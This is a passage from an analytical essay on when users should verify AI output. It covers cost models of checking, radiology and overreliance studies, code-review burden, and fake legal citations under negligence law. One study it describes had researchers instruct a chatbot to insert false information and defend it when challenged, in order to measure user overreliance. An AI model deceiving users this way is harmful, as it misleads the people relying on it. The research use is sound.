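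If the published figures are taken at face value, checking the AI's diagnosis is better than accepting it only when an error is as bad as losing more than about 74 minutes, counting the harm to the patient. Working alone is better than accepting when an error is as bad as losing more than about 36 minutes. Checking is therefore never the best choice for this radiologist, who should accept the AI's diagnosis if an error falls below the 36-minute threshold and ignore it otherwise. Some errors would harm nobody, since one wrong label out of 14 counts as a failure, but a serious missed diagnosis would be far worse for a patient than losing 36 minutes.

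Huang and colleagues have no separate estimate of the loss. They assume that the radiologist put the optimal amount of effort into checking, and calculate the stakes that would make that true. The difference to the radiologist between success and failure comes out at 4,646 seconds, or about 77 minutes. With those stakes, the model implies that the radiologist should have worked alone, which would have saved about 189 seconds per case.

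This method can show that someone should have ignored the AI, but it can't show that they checked too little, because a careless radiologist would look like one who cares less about mistakes. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to get the loss from another source or report results for a range of losses. Agarwal and colleagues report a range, leaving open the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. Huang and colleagues describe their calculation as a way to map data onto the model, not as evidence that the model is right.

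The experiment also shows why one accuracy figure may not be enough. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent helped the radiologists, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

### Doubting, checking and relying

A researcher who has all six numbers still has to know whether the user checked. All 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking. The review distinguishes reliance and checking from scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.

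Any one of the three can change without the others changing. In one study in the review, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A person can also reject a correct answer without checking anything.

Six is a generous count, because it includes studies that infer checking from its results. One measured how many errors people detected, which depends on both how often they checked and how well. Self-reported satisfaction is no better as a measure, because people in another study preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

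Blanchard and colleagues suggest recording what people do, such as whether they open sources, revise answers or keep going back to the model. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports a test of this with 77 people, who ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to include false information in each task and to defend it if anyone objected. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

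The researchers then looked for patterns that went with keeping more of the false information:

- **Copying:** On the trip task, people who kept more errors often pasted five or six times in a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading the task:** People who kept fewer errors often began by scrolling through the instructions or the article.
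- **Going back to the chatbot:** On the survival task, people who relied on it heavily returned to it for each item. Others read its answer once and then ranked all the items themselves.
- **Editing:** On the article task, people who kept fewer errors made small, precise changes. Others scrolled quickly and pasted long passages.
- **Asking follow-up questions:** Some people paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

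In the last pattern, people did try to check. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another disagreed with the chatbot, discussed the reasons with it, and reported that "it convinced me". Their final answers alone might not show that they had thought about the problem. However, they checked with the same chatbot that had made the mistake, so their detection rate was probably very low.

The paper objects that measures based on results can't distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". But its own measure has the same problem, because it defines heavy reliance by how much false information people kept, or how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it. It also gives each short stretch of activity the score for the whole task, so a few seconds of copying may count as a sign of overreliance because of a mistake the person made ten minutes later.

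Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task. The researchers warned them that they might lose pay if they didn't take part seriously, but set no penalty for individual errors. Under those conditions, pasting a paragraph without checking it may well have been a sensible use of time. The paper acknowledges that time pressure could explain some of the behaviour, and that 77 people are too few to build a model to predict overreliance.

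Behaviour in real workplaces is just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for finding pulmonary embolisms (blockages in the arteries of the lungs). The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. They didn't become faster, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, but each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the radiologists were rejecting fewer false alarms or only fewer correct flags.

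### Calculating what a check is worth

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by fixing the odds and costs in advance. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* sets every probability and cost in the 74 scenarios where language models could pay to test a collaborator, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much a test would improve later decisions and subtract its price.

In one scenario, a team working in an archive can test a junior source for 0.30 units. On average, the result would reduce later losses by only 0.046, so the test leaves the team about 0.25 worse off. Six of the seven models chose to test. For one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the source succeeded and the model made the best possible choices afterward, so anyone who judged it only by those later choices would have missed the mistake.

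Skipping the test was right in 32 scenarios, and in 17 of those even a free test would have been useless. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of the 32. The test was worth buying in the other 42 scenarios, but some models skipped it in some of them. A measure that counted only missed checks would not have treated the unnecessary tests as mistakes.

These results don't show how people behave, but people could be given the same choices. Applying the results to everyday use would be harder, because nobody there tells a user how likely an answer is to be wrong or how much a check will help.

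### A study that could tell the difference

A small user study could combine known costs with a record of who checked. Participants might answer questions about invented leases, with a language model's suggested answer to each question. They couldn't look up the invented leases online, so they could check an answer only by opening the lease, which the software can record.

The researchers would tell participants that 80% of the suggested answers are right and pay them 10 cents for every minute left at the end of the session, so that time has a price. A wrong answer would cost the participant 50 cents or $2, and the link beside each answer would lead either to the relevant clause or to the start of a long lease.

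Before the main study, one group would answer questions without AI and another would have to check every suggested answer. Suppose the first group takes six minutes and is right 95% of the time. The second takes one minute with a link to the clause and five with a link to the whole lease, and catches 90% of errors either way. The average cost of each option, in cents, is then:

| Loss to participant if wrong | Link | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Best choice |
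|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | Clause | 10 | 22 | 63 | Accept |
| 50 cents | Whole lease | 10 | 62 | 63 | Accept |
| $2 | Clause | 40 | 27 | 70 | Check |
| $2 | Whole lease | 40 | 67 | 70 | Accept |

Accepting an answer without checking it is unreasonable only when a mistake costs $2 and the link leads to the clause. If each participant sees all four combinations equally often, someone who always makes the best choice has an overreliance rate of about 78%, because they accept every wrong answer in the other three combinations. Someone who checks everything has a rate of 10%, but the checking costs them about 23 cents per question.

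The study would also get more information from each person than the overreliance rate provides. That rate uses only the questions where the suggested answer is wrong, about four of the 20, but the researchers can see on all 20 whether the participant opened the lease. They should also record how long it stayed open, since a person can open the lease without reading it.

The times are group averages, so the researchers should be careful about judging individuals. When a mistake costs $2, a check is worth about 23 cents, so a participant who needs three minutes to find and understand the clause is right to skip it. Some people may also dislike reading leases so much that they would pay more than 10 cents to avoid a minute of it. The researchers could measure this with the bidding method from the maze studies.

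At the end, the researchers would ask participants how many suggested answers they thought were wrong and how long they thought a check took. Asking people to think aloud during the task would be less useful. *Behavioral Indicators* reports that participants in its pilot tests either stopped talking or, if someone was supervising them, found thinking aloud an extra burden.

The answers would help explain unreasonable choices. A participant who thinks 95% of the suggested answers are right will value a check at only about 6 cents when a mistake costs $2. That is less than the 10 cents the check costs, so they go wrong by overestimating how often the suggestions are right. Another participant might know that 20% are wrong and that a check takes a minute, and still accept every answer when a mistake costs $2. Unless they find checking unusually unpleasant, they are probably not weighing the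 costs at all.

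## Can sensible choices by users still harm others?

The participants in that proposed study would bear the whole loss from their mistakes. At work, an employer, client or colleague often bears most of the loss from a person's mistakes, so the best choice for that person can still leave others worse off.

Three recent models show how sensible choices by users can still harm others. They use invented numbers rather than observations of real people. Evidence from software projects and courts supports only part of this concern.

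### When the worker saves effort and the employer pays

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker has the same three options as the club treasurer. The employer judges only whether the result is correct and doesn't see how the worker got it.

In the main example, the worker gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Doing the task by hand takes effort, which lowers the worker's payoff by 5 × (1 − β), where β is *execution efficiency*, a measure of how easily the worker does the task. The employer counts 30% of that effort as its own cost, since harder work may require higher pay.

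For a worker with an efficiency of 0.7, doing the task by hand costs 5 × 0.3 = 1.5:

| | By hand | AI, unchecked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to worker | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.5 = 3.0 | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Value to employer | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.45 = 7.05 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 | −2.15 |

Accepting the AI's result saves the worker 1.5 in effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, so the worker loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 and gains 0.1 overall. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, so the employer loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6. The reduced effort offsets only 0.45 of that, which leaves the employer with a net loss of 2.15, more than 20 times the worker's gain.

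The worker could check the AI's result instead. Checking effort, s, ranges from 0 to 1 and costs the worker s. It catches this share of the AI's errors:

Detection rate = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs)

Here α is *verification reliability*, or how good the worker is at finding errors. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and a caught error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 1.5 = 9 to the worker, who then redoes the task. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

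0.35 × 9 × 2α > 1

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if α is above about 0.16. Further effort always catches fewer errors than the first bit did, so a worker below that level is better off not checking at all. At 0.16, even the greatest possible effort would catch only 24% of errors.

The same calculation gives the employer a threshold of about 0.02, because the employer gains more from each caught error and bears less of the effort. A worker with a reliability of 0.1 has no reason to check, although the employer wants them to. This worker has no regret if only their own losses count. Even workers who check may check too little for the employer, who is worse off than without AI until reliability reaches about 0.38.

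### Why a little more skill can change everything

Two hypothetical workers each have an efficiency of 0.8 and a cost of 1 for doing the task by hand. One has a verification reliability of 0.35 and the other 0.36, so with full effort they would catch 41% and 42% of errors. The first should do every task by hand, while the second should give every task to the AI and put an effort of 0.76 into checking each result.

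The switch is this abrupt because each task a worker delegates to the AI has the same expected gain or loss, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A tiny improvement in checking can turn a small loss into a small gain, and the worker then goes from delegating no tasks to delegating all of them.

At this point, the choice makes almost no difference to the two workers. But the employer gets 7.2 from the worse checker, whose results are right 75% of the time, and only 7.05 from the better one, whose results are right 74.3% of the time. Training people to check can therefore leave the employer slightly worse off if it stops too early. With this efficiency, the employer gains from the switch only when reliability is above about 0.39.

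Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegation becomes more awkward the more a worker does it. Some workers then gave the AI only part of their work, which made the switch more gradual. Others still delegated more than was good for the employer.

### Can better AI make things worse?

Suppose the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, and a worker has an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking reliability of only 0.1. With the old AI, delegating would have saved this worker 1 in effort but lost 1.4 in expected success, so the worker did the task by hand. With the new AI, delegating loses only 0.7, so the worker accepts its results unchecked. The employer now gets correct results 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

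The same improvement helps the employer if the worker was already delegating. For the worker with an efficiency of 0.7, the employer's value rises from 4.9 to 6.2.

The harm is also limited to a narrow range of AI accuracy. The worker who is bad at checking starts delegating when the AI is about 68% accurate, but the employer benefits only once it is about 74% accurate. An AI that is more accurate than the worker is above this range, so both the worker and the employer prefer delegation to work by hand. They can still disagree about checking, because the employer loses more from each error that gets through.

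An employer could reduce the conflict by paying more for correct results. If the worker with an efficiency of 0.7 gets slightly more than 1 extra unit for each success, delegating no longer saves the worker enough to be worthwhile. The employer then gets about 6.3, which is less than before AI but more than 4.9.

The employer can also pay for visible checking. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, and this worker then starts to check at a reliability of 0.13 instead of 0.16. If the worker's reliability is 0.3, the reward raises checking effort from 0.62 to 0.90. The employer's loss compared with work by hand falls from 0.52 to 0.27, even with the reward included.

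Overall, the reward reduces the range of workers for whom AI leaves the employer worse off, but it can also lead people who would have done the task themselves to use the AI. For example, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.33 switches from working by hand to using the AI and checking it. Accuracy rises slightly, from 75% to 75.4%, but the employer ends up 0.13 worse off because the reward costs more than the improvement is worth. A real employer would also have to observe the effort workers put into checking. Software can record that someone opened a document, but a worker who earns a bonus for opening documents may not read them.

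Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the thresholds easy to see. They don't test the model on real workers, apart from a calculation for one radiologist that assumes the model is right.

### Advice that ends the search too soon

In these examples, the AI harms the employer by making more mistakes than the worker would have made. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that AI advice can make decisions worse even if it is never wrong. In the paper's model, a person receives the advice, decides how much more evidence to gather, and then acts. The advice may lead them to stop gathering evidence.

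The paper's main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the illness is severe and 1 if it is mild, but −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful. Not treating is always worth 0. The doctor can run tests, which cost more the more they reduce uncertainty. The AI flags every severe case and nothing else.

For 1,000 patients, the model's formulas imply these results:

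| Patients | Value of treating each one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with severe illness | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| 300 with mild illness | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 whom treatment would harm | −3 | 9 | 0 |

Without AI, the doctor's decisions are worth 86 × 3 + 133 × 1 − 9 × 3 = 364. With AI, they are worth 100 × 3 = 300, or 17.6% less. The doctor now treats every severe case but none of the mild ones. Without AI, a test could reveal a severe illness, which treatment helps a lot. Once the AI has ruled that out, a test can only reveal a mild illness, and treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients. More testing is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so the doctor treats none of them.

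The doctor is better off, though. Testing takes effort equivalent to 244 without AI and none with it, so the total after subtracting effort rises from 120 to 300. Anyone who counts the doctor's effort as fully as the patients' health should welcome this AI. It does harm only if we judge the decisions by their effect on patients. People often judge doctors this way, and patients with mild illness don't benefit from the time the doctor saves.

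Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states. For example, suppose treatment would either help or harm, and a doctor tests until they are 90% sure which. If the AI's advice leaves the doctor less than 90% sure, they keep testing until they are 90% sure. If it makes them more than 90% sure, they stop, more confident than the tests would have made them. Either way, the doctor's decisions are at least as good on average as they would be without the advice. The proof covers any number of possible actions and any payoffs, as long as the cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes.

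This guarantee covers fewer everyday cases than it may seem to. It assumes that advice is either right or wrong, as a spending total is. But a lease summary can be sound, misstate a clause or leave one out, and a user may look for one fault and not the other. The guarantee also assumes that people know how accurate the advice is, so it would not have protected the people in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, who trusted a model that was almost always wrong.

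With three or more states, making the advice more informative can also make decisions worse before it makes them better. Perfect advice would remove the problem because it would leave nothing to investigate. Some of the losses are small. In another example, advice leads a reviewer to shift attention from three important categories to a routine one, and the value of the decisions falls by 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues also consider how hard the advice is to understand. If the doctor can interpret the AI's flag without effort, they use it, stop testing, and make decisions worth 300. If interpreting it takes more effort than learning the same thing from a test, the doctor ignores the flag, tests as before, and makes decisions worth 364. Advice that is easier to understand can therefore be worse for patients.

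This doesn't undermine the case for making answers easier to check, because the doctor's tests are as expensive as before and only the AI has become easier to understand.

### Copying people who don't check

Someone who skips a check may also make skipping it seem normal to others. Biswas simulated 400 users who repeatedly either solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer, or verified it. The users learned from experience how good the AI was. The most worrying results come from a setting with hard tasks and a poor AI.

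In one version, users also saw what their neighbours in a network had done in the previous round. Accepting answers unchecked became more attractive when more neighbours did it:

Appeal of accepting = expected value of the AI's answer − effort + s × share of neighbours who accepted unchecked

Without social influence, overreliance was about 0.30 and users checked 29% of the time. With strong social influence, overreliance rose to about 0.51 and users checked only 0.4% of the time, even though the AI was no worse and checking was no harder.

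When users learned only how well the AI had worked for their neighbours, their opinions of it became more alike, but overreliance stayed at about 0.30. Having a few people with many connections in the network made a difference only when users copied each other's opinions directly. Then, if the best-connected users started out sceptical of the AI, overreliance fell to 0.27.

Biswas then tried to reverse the damage, starting from a moderate social influence of 0.3:

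| Change | Share of answers checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Users also see which neighbours check | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social influence at 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking at a quarter of its cost | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible reduced overreliance from 0.49 to zero, while weakening social influence reduced it only to 0.39. Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than making checks easier.

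But these changes weren't equally strong. Biswas set the influence of visible checking at 1.0, more than three times the influence of unchecked acceptance. A correct answer is also worth 1 in the model, so a user whose neighbours all check gets as much from joining them as from being right. It is unsurprising that this worked. With weaker settings, the recovery was only partial.

Making answers easier to check tripled the share that users checked, but regret rose slightly, probably because users who still skipped the check lost more by skipping it.

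The simulation shows that copying alone could stop people from checking, but not that real users copy each other this strongly. Biswas suggests an experiment that varies whether people see others accepting answers or checking them.

### Who reviews the extra code?

*Technical debt* is a programmers' term for the future work that results from taking shortcuts now. *AI Debt* (2026) extends the idea to AI outputs that people produce faster than they check them. It argues that judges, teachers, managers and colleagues often have to do the checking that the user skipped. This argument concerns who does the work and does not measure how much there is.

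The companies that build the models can also leave work to users. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Those who reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers were more likely to say they verified outputs (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others), though this may be partly because people who check more notice more problems.

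The best workplace evidence comes from software development, because companies record who wrote and reviewed each change. A developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. If AI lets developers write more code, their colleagues have more to review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Reviewing changed as follows:

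| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows set the earlier level at 100. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting. If the percentages and totals cover roughly the same months, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

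So the work did move to reviewers, and the reviewers passed much of it to machines. But the expected damage did not appear. If more bad code had passed review, developers should have undone more changes, but the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that AI-written changes were just as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval.

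One possible explanation is that many of the old reviews weren't worth the time they took, so reviewing fewer changes would be a sensible response to a larger workload. Another is that there are errors nobody has found yet, since people rarely undo a change they don't know is faulty. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Their results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found that code written with AI was no harder for later developers to work on.

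The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have fewer ways to cope. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits (saved changes to a project).

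Ten extra reviews seem too few to account for 164 missing commits, since each would have to displace about 16. The paper also found that contributors had to rework more code and that core contributors looked after more projects, which may explain some of the difference. The results are still evidence that saving newcomers time can make more work for experienced people.

Human review of AI-written code also seems to depend on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as before AI agents became common. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. A small number of prolific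 contributors may therefore account for most of the unreviewed AI code. If so, a rule aimed at them would help more than one that burdened everyone who uses AI.

### Can AI take over the reviewing?

Some reviewers respond by using AI themselves. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Reviewers still do some checking, since 89% also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

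Automated reviews may also change what people submit. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. It found that the tool reduced maintainers' mental load, but that contributors then relied more on AI agents to write and submit their contributions. More pull requests failed, apparently because maintainers found it harder to judge whether they were useful. Contributions rose for the first few months, then fell below those of comparable projects without the tool.

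Another approach is to have the author do more of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people who have reviewed code, recommends that projects make AI use, ownership, risk and supporting evidence visible before anyone reviews a change. An author who has just run a test can attach the result in seconds, while a reviewer might need half an hour to set up the same test. Asking the author for evidence can therefore reduce the total work as well as share it more fairly.

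### Who pays for fake citations?

When a lawyer files a document without checking its citations, the opposing lawyers and the judge have to look them up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges complain fake citations distract from the merits of their cases. By then, courts around the world had issued an estimated 712 decisions about AI-invented content, about 90% of them in 2025.

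That count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. The total had roughly tripled in less than ten months.

This doesn't show that lawyers and other filers became more careless, because they were probably also using AI more. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara County complaints that researchers examined, up from almost none in 2022. But AI use is hard to measure. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Without a reliable count of AI-assisted filings, nobody can say what share of them contain fake citations, or whether that share is rising. The database also leaves out fake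 citations that nobody noticed.

Courts have ordered some attorneys to pay for the work that fake citations create for others. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case ordered an attorney to pay the other side's legal costs, up to $10,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York attorney had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered false citations.

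These sums probably cover much more than looking up the cases, and they come from disputes serious enough for a judge to punish someone. They shift the cost back to the person who filed the false citations, but only after someone else has found the problem and taken it to a judge. Even then, the New York lawyers had trouble getting paid, and the judge noted that the attorney had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves.

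## Is a user who did not check to blame?

A judge who orders an attorney to pay for false citations blames the attorney for not checking them. That seems fair when the attorney could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, but the same blame would be harsh on a café owner whose lease summary left out a clause. Who deserves blame depends on whether skipping the check was reasonable for the user, whether it was careless towards other people, and who could have prevented the error with the least effort. A user can have good reason to skip a check and still be careless towards the people affected, even when a software company could have prevented the error with far less effort than the user or those people.

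### A missed check on a barge

Negligence law decides when people must pay for harm they caused by being careless. Its best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

Two workers had adjusted the mooring lines badly, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had left 21 hours earlier.

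Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take them is liable if

B < P × L

The answer depends on the circumstances, since having someone aboard matters more in a storm or a crowded harbour. Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since even a careful bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that someone should have been aboard during working hours, in a harbour where crews were constantly moving barges.

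The court also considered the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. If the bargee had been there to complain about the mooring lines, the workers would have ignored him, so his absence made no difference to the collision. But he would have noticed the leak and called the tugs. The barge's owner therefore bore a third of the sinking loss and none of the collision loss.

This distinction applies to the two café owners. Both were equally careless in skipping the ten-minute check of the cited clauses, but the owner whose summary left out the liability clause would have suffered the same loss even with the check.

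### A good choice for the treasurer, at others' expense

The formula also works for checking an AI's output, as long as P × L includes only the loss that the check would prevent. Take the earlier example in which a wrong total takes up 300 minutes of the club treasurer's time and 2,700 minutes of other people's. With a model that is right 95% of the time and a 25-minute check, the average losses in minutes are:

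| Choice | Treasurer's loss | Everyone's loss together |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 150 |
| Check | 27.85 | 41.35 |
| Do it alone | 30 | 30 |

Accepting the total is best for the treasurer but careless towards everyone else, because half an hour of adding up receipts would prevent an average loss of 150 minutes. The treasurer may have reasoned well but left out other people's time.

Under a strict application of the formula, even a treasurer who did the 25-minute check would be negligent, because adding up the receipts by hand takes only about four minutes more on average and prevents another 15 minutes of loss. That verdict would be silly, partly because nobody knows the error rate or the loss well enough to make such a fine distinction.

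The formula also counts only average losses. Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that this leaves out the cost of bearing risk, so the formula can excuse people who skip a precaution worth taking. A café owner with a small chance of losing their home might reasonably spend more time on the lease than the average loss would justify.

Some legal theorists reject this kind of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), economic analysis has historically been the dominant theory of tort law, but its rivals emphasise justice, rights and duties. On such a view, one person can have a duty to another to check something even if checking takes more effort than it saves. This is most plausible for professionals, who have promised to be careful and are paid for it.

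### What does a lawyer have to check?

Lawyers are a useful test case because their duties are written down. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, gives national guidance on using generative AI (GAI). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules that govern AI in New York's courts, quotes the opinion's standard for how much a lawyer must review. The right amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer can review less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

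This standard is close to the cost-inclusive definition, since the tool largely determines the chance of an error and the task determines how much harm an error would do. But the standard doesn't include the time a check takes, so a lawyer can't skip one just because it would take all afternoon.

Williams objects that lawyers rarely have the evidence this standard requires. A tool that summarises short documents well may do badly with long ones, and a model can change while its name stays the same. Even under ideal conditions, a lawyer would have to check 299 random outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tool's outputs are wrong.

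New York's court system adopted its own policy in March 2026, with a model rule that individual judges can choose to apply. Under the rule, anyone who files a document must "carefully review" any part written with AI and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they have done so, and a judge can punish them if they haven't. People can argue about how careful the general review must be, but the rule makes no allowance for invented cases.

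Courts were already punishing lawyers for citing fictitious cases before such rules existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for this in 2023. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that attorneys in the early cases repeatedly said they were "unaware" that an AI could make things up, or had thought it worked like a legal database.

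That excuse is partly convincing if we are judging whether the lawyers reasoned well from what they believed. It is much weaker under negligence law, which generally depends on what a reasonable person in their position would have known. New York's guidance on professional competence tells lawyers to keep up with the risks of the technology they use. After more than a thousand cases of invented citations, a lawyer who still doesn't know about them has also failed to keep up with those risks.

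A written policy doesn't always help. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of them still filed documents containing invented material, and the court ordered that lawyer to take training courses on AI. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. This seems too generous to the lawyer, because anyone who cites a case in court knows that the case has to exist, whatever the tool's error rate.

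Looking up citations is also cheap compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each lookup takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 40 minutes, which costs $200 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. If one AI-drafted brief in ten contains an invented case, and the lookup always finds it, checking saves money overall when an invented case does more than $2,000 of damage to everyone affected. Opposing lawyers at the same rate would reach that figure in less than seven hours of work.

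Sanctions can make the check worthwhile for the lawyer too. If the penalty is $10,000, a lawyer who cares only about money should look up the cases as long as other people notice more than one in five of the invented ones. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions make failing to check cost more than checking. Sanctions probably do have this effect on many lawyers, but clearly not on all, because invented citations keep appearing in court. Some lawyers may still think the risk is tiny, or that nobody will notice.

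### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Lawyers have to check more than citations, because they are responsible for everything in a document. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that greater efficiency from AI brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj says lawyers have to check so much because the models cannot determine whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached it.

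Yuvaraj's shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents the paradox as a hypothesis and cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false or inaccurate information between 17% and 33% of the time.

The earlier formulas show what would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold. Suppose that a lawyer checks every draft, catches every error and redoes the faulty drafts from scratch without making mistakes. Then:

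Time saved by AI = c_w − [c_v + (1 − p)c_w] = p × c_w − c_v

If a research memo takes ten hours by hand, using an AI to draft it would save time whenever a check took less than about 6.7 hours, even if a third of the drafts were wrong. A lawyer who can repair a faulty draft without starting again would save even more. So the paradox holds only if checking takes most of the time the work would have taken.

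In the commentary, Yuvaraj argues that trusting AI more makes mistakes more harmful to clients, and so makes checking more important. But a check can become more important without taking longer. Higher stakes may justify a more thorough check, but there is no obvious reason for the extra time to match the time saved.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that the paper has no data on how long checking takes. It also points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It calls the error studies outdated, which is a fair criticism when models change this quickly. But its own evidence for the time saved is a passing reference to one study of firms, and it gives no figures.

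A reader with more than 30 years in legal practice replied in the comments that verifying an invented case is different from verifying a real one. A lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that the case doesn't exist, a problem textbooks don't create. The reader added that much of the burden comes from what an AI leaves out.

The difficulty of checking for omissions is the best argument for the paradox. As Williams notes, a lawyer can find a binding decision that the AI missed only by redoing the research. Checking for omissions therefore takes close to c_w, and the saving disappears. This fits with Law Journal Newsletters (2026), which observes that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

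Even where the paradox holds, it doesn't excuse a lawyer who skips the check, because the lawyer can do the research without AI.

### Why blaming the user can be unfair

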